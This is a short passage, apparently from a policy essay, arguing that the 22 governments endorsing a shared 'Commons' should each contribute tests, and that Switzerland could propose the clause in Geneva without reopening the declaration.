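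The clause covers only the governments that endorsed the Commons. Asking half of the declaration's signatories to contribute would require 45 countries, about twice the 22 that had joined by February. Even with this narrower scope, some of those 22 might withdraw if given a task and a deadline. Small countries could object that they have nobody to write a test. It would be reasonable to let several of them submit one together. A government could also contribute a trivial test, so an outsider has to try the tests as well as count them.

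The numbers are negotiable. Ten tests from eight countries would be a poor result, but everyone in Geneva would know the count. Switzerland could propose the clause to the 22 endorsers now without reopening the declaration, because the Commons has its own framework and list of supporters.
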